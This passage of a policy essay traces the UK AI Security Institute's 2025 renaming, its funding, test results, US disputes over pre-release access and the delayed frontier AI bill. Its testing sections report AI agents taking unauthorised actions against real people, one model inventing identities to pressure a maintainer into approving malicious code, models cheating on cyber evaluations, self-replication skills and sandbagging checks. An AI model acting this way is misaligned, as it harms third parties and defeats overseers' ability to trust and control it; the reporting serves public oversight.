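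The timing supports them, and so does the odd exclusion of freedom of speech. Ministers promised that the institute would stay out of that subject, which the founding paper had not listed among AISI's priorities for testing. The closest listed priority was disinformation, which some critics regard as a cover for policing opinion. In Paris three days earlier, Vance had attacked ideological bias and censorship, and the British exclusion answers both complaints. Kyle also had earlier evidence of how American politicians felt about the word "safety". Axios noted that a bill from the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, which would have set up a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability", had passed its committee stage in 2024.

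Kyle's remarks about loss of control are harder to explain as only an attempt to please Vance. In his Munich speech he called the loss of control over AI catastrophic, in the same week that Vance had mocked "hand-wringing about safety". Meyer wrote that AISI no longer seemed to be concerned with AI running amok, but he was working from the press release, and the speech contradicts him. AISI's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, also said that the institute still took seriously the problem of keeping control of AGI-like systems, meaning AI with roughly human-level general ability.

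Hashim thought the renaming refocused the institute on catastrophic risk. He argued that campaigners had pressed governments in 2023 to treat bias and ethics as part of AI safety, which had made it harder to get anything done because Republicans would reject a whole package over one part they disliked. Calling the work "security" might protect it. If he is right, Kyle was courting Washington so that AISI could continue the work its safety researchers cared about most.

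### A retreat from social harms?

Birtwistle objected mainly to the loss of the bias work. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said the government risked leaving "a whole range of harms" unaddressed after promising to tackle them through AISI. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics.

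Kyle replied in his statement of 24 February that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, the checking of AI systems by their makers, users or outside auditors. This is a partial answer, because Kyle did not claim that either scheme would examine unreleased frontier models, and AISI was the public body with access to them. AISI would be well placed to find out before release whether a new model gives worse medical advice to some groups than to others, but Kyle had told it to concentrate on other things.

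Other critics wanted different changes. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* warned against looking only at misuse, which it compared to worrying about an aeroplane's pilot but not the safety of the aeroplane itself. It did not object to the new name. By contrast, Ayesha Bhatti, who works on digital policy at the Center for Data Innovation, complained in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* that AISI still spent too much effort on "narrow AI risk". She wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" that would help organisations use AI.

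### A clearer label for the same work?

Kyle and Hogarth denied that anything important had changed. Hogarth said in the press release that AISI's focus "from the start has been on security". Kyle told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities AISI's staff had always had.

The institute's original remit was broader than security, so it is too strong to say that security was always its focus. In the institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that "both AI safety and security are in scope", and The Independent recalled Sunak's promise that AISI would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the most extreme.

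Kyle may still have been right about where AISI put its effort, since a government can list a subject and give it little attention. Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that AISI concentrated on the gravest risks, but they also listed effects on society among its tests and said it was funding research into the systemic risks of AI. Meyer found that AISI had invited grant applications on the kinds of social harm that ministers now excluded, so it had acted on the subject as well as listing it.

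Staff numbers, grants and test results from before and after February 2025 would show how much AISI gave up. If it had hardly tested for bias, the exclusion changed little and Kyle's description was mostly fair, but if it closed a working programme, Birtwistle was right. Kyle's motive is harder to establish, because the evidence is circumstantial without internal documents. A draft of the new name from before Trump's election in November 2024 would support his account, while advice to ministers about the likely American reaction would support Hashim's.

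Early evidence suggests that "security" meant more than crime and hostile states, and included loss of control, which few people would first associate with the word. In the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, AISI offered grants of up to £200,000 for research on subjects including the oversight and control of highly capable systems. Washington's influence probably explains the timing and some of the phrasing of Kyle's announcement, but AISI's work changed less than the phrasing suggested, since it dropped bias but kept loss of control.

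### The American institute changes its name in June

On 3 June 2025, Donald Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also renamed the Biden-era US AI Safety Institute, calling it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

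Much of CAISI's technical work resembled AISI's. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for risks in cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons. But Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" and did not mention loss of control, which Kyle had called catastrophic. Lutnick also gave CAISI a task that AISI does not have: representing American interests abroad and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

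American commentators disagreed much as British ones had. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described the institute as keeping the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. The evidence better supports Carvao, because Lutnick changed the institute's duties as well as its name.

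The British and American governments later agreed, in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, that the two institutes should pursue a "shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". AISI's American partner had instructions to oppose foreign rules that Washington considered burdensome, which could easily include a British law binding OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

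## What the institute has done under its new name, 2025 to 2026

Peter Kyle promised in February 2025 that the renamed institute's work would not change. But by December its director, Beaumont (2025), had written in *Our 2025 year in review* that AISI had moved to "a clearer, more focused remit, reflected in our new name". He did not list anything that AISI had given up, but its budget, staff and publications give a fair idea of what the new name meant in practice.

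### Staff and money

AISI's technical team roughly tripled between 2024 and 2026. In May 2024, AISI reported more than 30 researchers. *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October 2026, reported more than 100 technical specialists (Narayan, 2026). The two counts are over two years apart and may not cover quite the same jobs, so they do not show how much of the growth came after the renaming. The growth does make it unlikely that ministers renamed AISI in order to shrink it.

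The institute's leaders came from intelligence and AI research. Adam Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, also advised the prime minister on AI.

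The AI Security Institute (AISI) says its budget is £66 million a year, and it has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. In June 2025 the Treasury's Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets several years ahead, gave AISI £240 million. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, this came out of £2 billion for Kyle's AI Opportunities Action Plan. The technology department's research settlement covered four years from April 2026. If the £240 million has to last all four, AISI would get an average of £60 million a year, slightly less than its stated budget even before inflation. That would keep its funding steady but leave little room for it to grow much larger.

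The 2026 Budget may have changed this, but the government's announcement does not show by how much. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes another £500 million in total for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but gives no separate figure for AISI or for cyber defence. The announcement also mentions £200 million from the last Spending Review, which probably covers a different set of programmes from AISI's £240 million because the amounts do not match.

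The £500 million equals more than seven years of AISI's budget, so it should not be counted as AISI's money. Cyber defence alone could use much of it. Narayan told Parliament in October that two pilot schemes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments, and that the government was urgently extending the programme. The Government Cyber Unit, rather than AISI, ran that work.

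### More on control, less on fairness

From April 2025, AISI published many more tests and tools for studying loss of control. Before the renaming, it had tested how well models act as agents, and in August 2024 it had set out plans for research on "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. In April 2025 it released RepliBench, a set of tasks that measures whether a model has the skills to copy itself to other computers. It also published a paper on how to check safety measures against an AI agent that is working against them. In October 2025 it released a free software library for other researchers to run experiments of this kind.

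AISI also expanded its alignment work. In November 2025 it described alignment tests of three Claude models, including an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5. In April 2026 it reported on whether recent models would sabotage AI safety research. Its Alignment Project chose its first 60 research projects in February 2026, with £27 million in total funding. Outside partners provided some of that money, but the total is several times the £5 million that the government put into AISI's first Challenge Fund in March 2025.

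AISI expanded its work on crime and hostile use, as Kyle had said it would. It published studies of AI-assisted fraud and an account of its efforts against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In 2026, a large share of its reports on individual models dealt with cyber-attacks.

AISI's research on society moved to different subjects. In December 2025 the journal *Science* published an AISI study of political persuasion with more than 76,000 participants. AISI also studied emotional reliance on chatbots, the use of AI agents in finance, and productivity at work. Several of these subjects have little to do with security in the ordinary sense. One of them, misinformation among voters, is close to free speech, which Kyle had told AISI not to focus on.

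No title or summary in AISI's list of posts since the renaming mentions bias or discrimination, and neither do any of the two dozen or so from the year before. This suggests that AISI gave up a plan to work on bias rather than a large existing programme, though the evidence is weak because short summaries can leave out a lot and AISI could have tested for bias without publishing the results. If so, Kyle's description of its priorities was mostly fair. A narrower version of Michael Birtwistle's complaint is still reasonable, because AISI had access to unreleased models under both names but published little evidence that it used this access to look for unfair treatment.

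AISI looked at risks other than misuse, which the Center for AI Policy had feared a security institute would ignore. Its record best fits Shakeel Hashim's reading that the renaming refocused the institute on catastrophic risk.

### Two years of test results

In December 2025, AISI published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first broad public account of its findings. The report draws on research on more than 30 models. Depending on the subject, testers asked a model questions with known answers, set it longer planning problems, or gave it tasks to carry out by itself in a simulated computer network. They usually ran each task ten times per model, because a model can succeed once and fail the next time. AISI then plotted the best score any model had reached by each date.

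| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on cyber tasks at the level of an apprentice | Under 9% in late 2023 | 50% on average in 2025 |
| Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% in mid-2025 |
| Success on 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% for two models in summer 2025 |
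| Expert time needed to defeat a leading model's safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete any of its expert-level cyber tasks, which typically require more than ten years of human experience. Models had overtaken people with doctorates on its open-ended biology questions in 2024. The experts scored about 38% on these questions, and by late 2025 the best models were scoring about 60% higher than the experts.

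The self-replication figure comes from simplified versions of the tasks a model would have to do in the real world. The best models did well at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled with later ones, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed outside controlled conditions. AISI also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found no case of a model reasoning openly about doing so, although a few models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. AISI accepted that its automated monitor could have missed subtler cases.

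Its findings on safeguards matter more for the debate over a law. AISI was still defeating the safeguards of every system it tested. Basic, widely known attacks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists hours to break. More capable models were not reliably better protected, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack in a public competition. AISI concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depended mostly on how much effort its developer put into them.

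In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In controlled trials, people who used AI to look up political issues ended up about as well informed as people who searched the internet. In the persuasion study, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In a separate survey of 2,028 people, a third had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the past year, and 4% did so daily.

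AISI broke every system it examined, so the trends report is not the superficial scrutiny that Heidy Khlaaf had feared. But AISI did not name any model or company in its own results, so readers cannot tell which developers protect their models badly.

### Tests of named models in 2026

AISI does name models in separate studies. In spring 2026 it found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had improved significantly on multi-step simulated cyber-attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish. In July AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which makes the scores harder to trust. In September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models.

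By then, AI agents had done something similar outside a simulation. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its testing systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI then reviewed 122 runs of one cyber challenge and found 10 in which an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

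The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond it in 9 of 43 runs. In one run it invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer's project did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

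AISI admitted that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, its normal practice in cyber tests, and had run them without the developers' cyber safeguards. It then stopped giving agents internet access as standard. The incident shows that a capable model, given a narrow task and internet access, sometimes took actions that nobody had authorised, and that AISI's controls did not stop it. Given the test conditions, it does not show how often the public version of a model would do this.

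AISI disclosed the incident within about a week, on 4 August, and published a longer investigation on 23 October, the same day Anthropic published its own. That is a good record for a public body reporting its own mistake. The incident also gave developers a reasonable question to ask before giving AISI another unreleased model, although American officials gave different reasons when they intervened that September.

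### How access works without a legal power

AISI gets access to unreleased models by agreement with their developers. By the end of 2025, the government had signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere. All three memoranda included commitments to work with AISI. AISI also made a research agreement with Google DeepMind that provides for shared data and joint publications. In May 2026, it formed a partnership with Microsoft on testing safeguards and dangerous capabilities.

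Companies usually let AISI test a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, through an online connection. AISI sends it tasks and records the answers while the model stays on the company's computers. Sometimes AISI gets access before public release, and sometimes the model has different safeguards from the public version. This can be useful because testers need to see a model without its protections to learn the worst it could do.

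AISI often does not get the ability to fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. A determined attacker with a stolen or freely available model could do this, so AISI warned that its results may understate what models can do. Such partial access attracts less attention than a refusal, but it weakens the finding that a government would most like to rely on, that a model is not dangerous.

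In other ways, companies cooperate more than a basic legal right to test would require. By July 2026 AISI was looking for weaknesses by attacking the internal monitors that leading companies use to watch their own AI systems. Beaumont wrote that AISI's joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards had uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. He thought developers kept coming back because the tests were rigorous and realistic. He had an interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible, because a company benefits from learning about a flaw before criminals do.

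AISI acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then shared results mainly within government and with the companies. It still withholds details of its most sensitive tests to prevent misuse, which is sensible. Leaving out the companies' names is harder to justify on those grounds, because knowing which models are badly protected helps customers as well as attackers.

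AISI can test open-weight models without their developers' consent because anyone can download them. In 2026 it found that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. About half a year after a new closed model is released, then, anyone in the world may be able to download one with similar cyber skills. If AISI has not had early access to the closed model, the government will have less time to prepare.

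### Models that AISI did not get, September 2026

For most of 2025 and early 2026, there was little public sign of trouble over access. In June 2026, the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively barred foreign users from both.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a group of approved partners and did not give it to AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that similar American organisations had received it. This was the first time AISI had been absent from pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's announcement said Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. The company said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible.

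Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep these models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security.

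A senior American official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before it shared new models with partners. The official also gave another reason: "Because they're American companies". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. AISI's new director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

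This differed from the missing models of 2024 because the companies may have been willing to share their models in September 2026. AISI depended on the companies' goodwill, which in turn depended on a foreign government.

### The October reversal

Ministers tried to recover the access through diplomacy. Narayan told Parliament that ministers had worked for several weeks with the companies and the US government "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before release. The talks began at a gathering of leading developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland and continued at meetings at the United Nations in New York. Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, met Donald Trump there on 22 September, the day of the new launches.

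On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, and that American companies could again share models with AISI before release. According to the Reuters account in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to requests for comment. The next day Narayan announced that AISI's scientists were testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon".

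Gemini 4 Argon was Google's most powerful model at the time. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September that Google was withholding it from the public and had released it only to a selected group. AISI was therefore testing the model before general release, but some users already had it by the time of Narayan's statement. The usefulness of the tests would depend on whether Google waited for the results before widening access, and Narayan did not say that Google had agreed to wait.

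The September reports concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, but the only model he named was Google's. He may have meant to include the other companies' models in "the latest generation", but his statement does not establish that AISI had received Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 or the new GPT-6 models, or that it would receive their successors on time. He also used the word "retain", although AISI had reportedly gone without access for a month.

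If the Telegraph was right, the outcome was a success for British diplomacy. American officials changed their minds within about three weeks of the first report. AISI's reputation probably helped, since neither they nor the companies would gain much from tests by a body that could not find anything. But the officials could make the same request before the next release.

### Does good testing make a law less urgent?

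The record since 2024 gives some support to Lord Vallance's view that voluntary testing is the right model. AISI has helped developers fix weaknesses and gained access to some of their internal defences. Companies might become more guarded if any flaw they showed AISI could lead to a fine. A separate regulator, which some people proposed in autumn 2026, would reduce that risk but not remove it, because the regulator would presumably want to see AISI's findings.

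A testing law would also have been of limited help in September. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a British law that applied to models on sale in Britain would not have covered it. The law could have covered Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models if the companies offered them to British customers, but the companies would then have faced contradictory demands from two governments. They might well have obeyed the American government and delayed their British launch. A legal right of access would have given ministers useful bargaining power, but it would not have settled the matter.

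The better argument for legislation concerns what happens after a test. AISI found that safeguards vary mainly because developers put different amounts of effort into them. Law can address that problem, since a legal minimum would bind careless companies as well as careful ones. Under the voluntary system, a developer can release a model even after AISI tells it that the model's safeguards fail against a well-known attack. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan advised companies to "not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks, but he had no power to make them follow that advice.

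AISI's expertise has also weakened Rishi Sunak's argument that the government should understand AI before legislating. The government's understanding is still far from complete, as AISI's trouble with its own cyber tests showed. But it now has three years of test results and more than 100 specialists, and in October 2026 AISI published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need. The officials who wrote that advice could probably help draft a legal duty for developers to follow it.

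Burnham still relied on requests. On 30 November he had AISI publish a letter about the growing risks, in which he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. Narayan had told Parliament in October that Britain could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the dangers of their own systems. With AISI, the government no longer relies on the companies alone to assess those dangers, provided they continue to give the institute access, but it still relies on them almost entirely to act on what AISI finds.

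## How the bill was put off during 2025

At the start of 2025 ministers were promising to consult "shortly" on the frontier AI bill, and Kyle had said that Britain would legislate within the year. By December they had published no consultation. Kyle had moved to another department, and his successor, Liz Kendall, preferred smaller measures to a single AI bill. Ministers gave later and later dates, changed what the bill would cover, and eventually stopped giving dates, but none announced that the government had abandoned its promise.

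### From "shortly" to "later this year"

SCL reported that the government made its January promise in a reply to MPs, agreeing that Britain needed legislation specifically on AI. Ministers were vaguer by 10 February, when Lord Vallance told peers that the government was still refining its proposals and would consult "in due course", according to Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament. He was clearer about the law's purpose, saying that existing regulators could deal with most AI and that a data bill then before Parliament covered some of the rest, which left the control of frontier models as the unregulated area.

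MPs questioned Vallance the next day, while Vance was in Paris attacking excessive regulation. "There is no Bill at the moment," Vallance told them, only discussions about what one might look like. According to the transcript published by UK Parliament, he could not give a timetable for the consultation either. He still expected the law to give AISI a statutory footing, but Kyle did not mention this in his Munich speech three days later. When the Labour MP Jon Pearce asked whether the bill would strengthen pre-release testing, Vallance said it was important that the big companies wanted to work with AISI, but did not say that the bill would strengthen testing.

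The Guardian reported the first postponement in late February. According to City AM's summary of the report, *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*, three Labour sources said that the bill, once expected before Christmas, would not appear until the summer at the earliest. Ministers were reluctant to do anything that might discourage investment in AI, particularly by American companies. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* attributed repeated delays to fear of a backlash from the Trump administration. In March the law firm Lewis Silkin warned clients in *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025) that the bill might not come at all.

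Both news reports describe a bill that would make companies submit their models to AISI for testing. In December, Kyle had spoken to MPs only of making the voluntary commitments binding. If the reports were right, ministers were delaying a stronger bill than the one they had described to Parliament.

On 29 April Vallance gave a new date for the consultation, "later this year", in an exchange recorded in Hansard (2025). He said ministers wanted proposals that were proportionate and would encourage investment. When Viscount Camrose asked about the bill's scope, Vallance replied that it would cover artificial general intelligence and new, cutting-edge AI, and that existing regulators would handle everything else. Hersey (2025), in *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist*, took this to mean that ministers were reserving the bill for more advanced systems than people had expected.

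That reading may go too far. Kyle had said in July 2024 that the law would deal with the systems of tomorrow, and Vallance's answer included new frontier models as well as general intelligence. But the answer was convenient for a government in no hurry, because ministers can always say there is still time to write a law for systems that do not exist yet.

### The copyright dispute

Meanwhile, the government was losing a series of votes about AI on another bill. The dispute began with a copyright consultation that ministers opened in December 2024.

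Developers train models on enormous quantities of text, images and music, much of it copied from the web. British law generally requires permission to copy a protected work. It makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material, but only for non-commercial research. Ministers proposed extending the exception to commercial AI training unless the owner of a work had opted out. This would have given developers a clear legal right to train models in Britain. Writers, musicians and publishers would have had to find and mark their own work to keep it out, with no reliable way of knowing whether a developer had complied.

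Vallance had told MPs in February that the difficulty was whether a machine breaks copyright when it goes through hundreds of thousands of books to learn how to write one. He said that anyone who reproduces large chunks of a book has plainly broken copyright, and nobody disputed that.

Parliament had no AI bill before it, but it was considering the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which dealt with such things as digital identity, health records and a map of underground pipes. Jackson (2025) reports in *UK Passes Data Bill Without Controversial AI Copyright Clause* that in January 2025 Baroness Kidron, a film-maker who sits in the House of Lords, proposed an amendment requiring the operators of AI models to disclose information about their training material. She wanted this because copyright owners can hardly sue a company, or sell it a licence, if they do not know that it has used their work.

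Peers supported her, but the Commons, where the government had a large majority, removed the amendment. The two Houses then sent the bill back and forth, a process known as ping-pong. Digital Policy Alert's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* records that the Lords agreed a new version, amendment 49B, on 12 May. When the Commons rejected it, peers sent back another version, 49D.

On 22 May, Kyle asked MPs to reject 49D (Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025)). He first made a concession, saying that he had believed an opt-out could bring the two sides together but "I now accept that that is not the case". He also regretted that, by naming a preferred option, he had appeared to take sides before everyone had been heard.

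But Kyle would not accept the amendment. Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative chair of the Commons culture committee, told him that commercial AI training on British copyright works was already illegal in Britain, and that owners only needed information to enforce the law. Kyle agreed that the law was certain but called it unfit for the digital age, since companies had already copied much of the material, usually abroad. As a compromise, several Labour MPs suggested that the bill give ministers a reserve power to require transparency if voluntary efforts failed. Kyle objected that he and his successors might use such a power in very different ways, which would create the instability he wanted to avoid.

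The Commons can also reject a Lords amendment because it would cost public money, and by convention peers do not then insist on the same amendment. The Commons rejected 49D for this reason, so peers had to write a new amendment, 49F, which imposed no duty on AI companies. Under the text in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, ministers would have to give their view of the scale of copyright infringement within three months of publishing a report on the subject, and then bring forward a draft bill on copyright and transparency.

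Chris Bryant, the minister for data protection, opposed this on 3 June. According to Hansard, he said he knew of no Act that had required a future bill and specified its contents, and he asked who would decide whether the draft was good enough. He argued that a transparency rule without enforcement would achieve nothing, because a company could refuse to answer. He also said other questions were unsettled, such as who, if anyone, owns the copyright in something an AI system produces. He wanted to legislate "in the round", after officials had worked through 11,500 responses to the consultation.

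Bryant was right about enforcement, and the amendment required the draft bill to provide for it. His argument that ministers could legislate faster without a draft bill now looks weaker. When MPs asked for a timetable, he could offer only "as soon as possible", and the government introduced no copyright bill that year.

Peers insisted on 49F anyway, which put the whole data bill at risk. A bill normally falls if both Houses insist on their positions on the same amendment and neither offers an alternative. A minister warned the Lords about this in a debate recorded in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* and called the prospect unprecedented for a bill that did nothing to weaken copyright. On 10 June Bryant told MPs that a real compromise would have to come from the AI companies and the creative industries themselves, and would need a "comprehensive picture".

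The two Houses settled on 11 June. Peers gave up their demand for the draft bill, and in return the amendments in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) cut the deadline for the government's reports from twelve months to nine. Hogan Lovells' *UK Data (Use and Access) Bill copyright clauses finally agreed* (2025) explains that ministers had to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development. The copyright report also had to cover models trained overseas and who should enforce the rules. Ministers had to give Parliament a progress statement within six months, and they promised peers and MPs a cross-party working group. The bill became law on 19 June, according to Mayer Brown's *Copyright and generative AI* (2025). It did not change copyright law, so Kidron's supporters had won some deadlines and the government's retreat from the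 opt-out, but no right to know what companies had copied.

### One bill for safety and copyright

To defeat the amendments, Kyle had to offer the creative industries something instead, and on 22 May he promised "a comprehensive solution in legislation" and expert working groups to prepare it. The Labour MP Bayo Alaba asked him when the promised bill on AI and intellectual property would arrive. Kyle said that he was already stretching what he was allowed to say, because the legislative programme was a matter for the King and the Leader of the House.

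In early June, before the Lords had given way, the Guardian reported that the frontier AI bill and the copyright law would be combined. According to Tech Monitor's summary of the report, *UK defers AI regulation bill*, Kyle would use the next session of Parliament to introduce a more extensive bill covering safety, copyright and other issues. It would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which sources thought might take place in May 2026, so the bill was delayed by at least a year. By July, Lewis Silkin was telling clients in its *AI regulation update* (2025) not to expect any British AI legislation soon.

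On 25 June 2025, an MP asked when the government planned to bring forward legislative proposals on AI. Bryant gave no date and said only that MPs would see the proposals once the government had some, according to Hansard. In November, a minister told the Lords that the government did not speculate about future parliamentary sessions and could not confirm the timing of any such bill, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025).

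On 29 April Vallance said the bill would cover only the most advanced AI and that a separate consultation would deal with copyright. By early June the bill was supposed to settle the bitter dispute over copyright as well. Kyle had assured companies in 2024 that he would not let MPs add extra measures to the bill, but he and his colleagues had now added copyright, the largest extra measure.

### Growth before regulation

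The most obvious explanation for the delays is that the government cared more about economic growth. On 13 January 2025 it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Kyle, in his first weeks in office, had commissioned from Matt Clifford. Clifford made 50 recommendations, and the government said it would take all of them forward. He wanted a twentyfold increase in public computing power by 2030, and "AI growth zones" where developers could get planning permission and electricity for data centres more quickly. He also recommended making the rules on text and data mining at least as competitive as the European Union's, which helped push ministers towards the copyright exception that caused them so much trouble.

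In the Lords three days later, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, called the action plan a wish list rather than a plan, but he particularly welcomed its language on regulation (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan*, 2025). Clifford had not proposed to abandon regulation. The government's reply promising a frontier AI law came out three days before the plan, and Kyle had announced both the plan and the law in the same statement in July 2024. Ministers evidently thought at first that they could do both.

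Ministers supported the growth agenda with staff, money and deadlines. By December 2025 they had announced four growth zones, while the consultation on the frontier AI bill was over a year late. The growth agenda explains well why the bill was a lower priority, but not why it slipped when it did, since growth was the government's priority throughout. It is also not obvious that Kyle's design for the bill would have harmed growth much, because he meant to bind only a handful of developers, most of them American, and had promised no new duties for the British businesses that would use their models.

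Some of those developers were also companies that ministers hoped would invest in Britain, so the growth explanation depends partly on what the companies and their government would accept.

### Relations with Washington

The evidence for American influence is fairly strong, though most of it comes from anonymous sources. Three people in the governing party gave the Guardian the same account. The timing also fits, because in January ministers had been promising the consultation "shortly", and the sources described the delay about a month after Trump took office. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had understood that the bill was "coming soon". TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* quotes her as saying the committee had asked Vallance whether the bill's absence was a response to Vance and Elon Musk's attacks on Europe's approach to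 AI.

At a public hearing, Pearce asked Vallance whether Trump's repeal of Joe Biden's executive order on AI had affected the drafting of the bill. Vallance did not quite answer, saying that there was no bill to affect and that AISI was carrying on as before. Later in the hearing he said it was "pretty pointless" to end up with "completely bespoke regulation in one country", and that Britain was working closely with the EU and the United States to find common ground. This was the closest any minister came on the record to saying that Britain would not act without the United States.

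His point about bespoke rules is sensible, but ministers could have acted on it without delaying the bill. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission had published a code of practice in July to help companies comply. American developers would therefore have to meet European requirements whatever Britain did. Ministers could have copied some of those requirements at little extra cost to the companies, although this would probably have annoyed the Trump administration as much as new British rules would have.

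There is also evidence against the American explanation. About two weeks before the Guardian's report, Kyle was reportedly confident that Trump would not object to mandatory testing. The bill was already late before Trump returned to office, because the consultation promised in July 2024 had not appeared by Christmas. His election in November may have made ministers hesitate, but it cannot explain the delay before then.

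Trump and Starmer signed the Tech Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit to Britain. It is a non-binding memorandum of understanding on cooperation in AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. At the same time, American companies announced investments in Britain worth about £31 billion, including £22 billion from Microsoft. The memorandum also contains the agreement between AISI and its American counterpart to promote secure AI innovation.

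Ministers had already postponed the bill twice by then, so the deal cannot have caused either delay, though the negotiations might have. Starmer had said in Washington on 27 February, within days of the Guardian's first report, that the two governments would begin work on an economic deal with advanced technology at its core. A government hoping for such a deal had good reason not to publish a bill aimed at America's leading technology companies. The memorandum does not require Britain to drop its AI bill, and no public document shows that the Americans asked for this. But after signing it, ministers had more to lose by reviving the bill.

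Britain had put off its frontier AI bill, but in mid-December newspapers reported that Washington had suspended the deal anyway because of wider trade disputes, including disagreements over food standards and Britain's tax on digital services.

### Copyright as a reason for waiting

Kyle said the second delay happened because the bill had grown, and the copyright dispute gives this some support. The Lords had repeatedly defeated the government. The issues were also hard to separate. Bryant told MPs that a transparency system for recorded music would look completely different from one for publishing, and that licensing would have to work differently for sound, words and images. Nobody could have drafted good rules on all of this by the summer of 2025.

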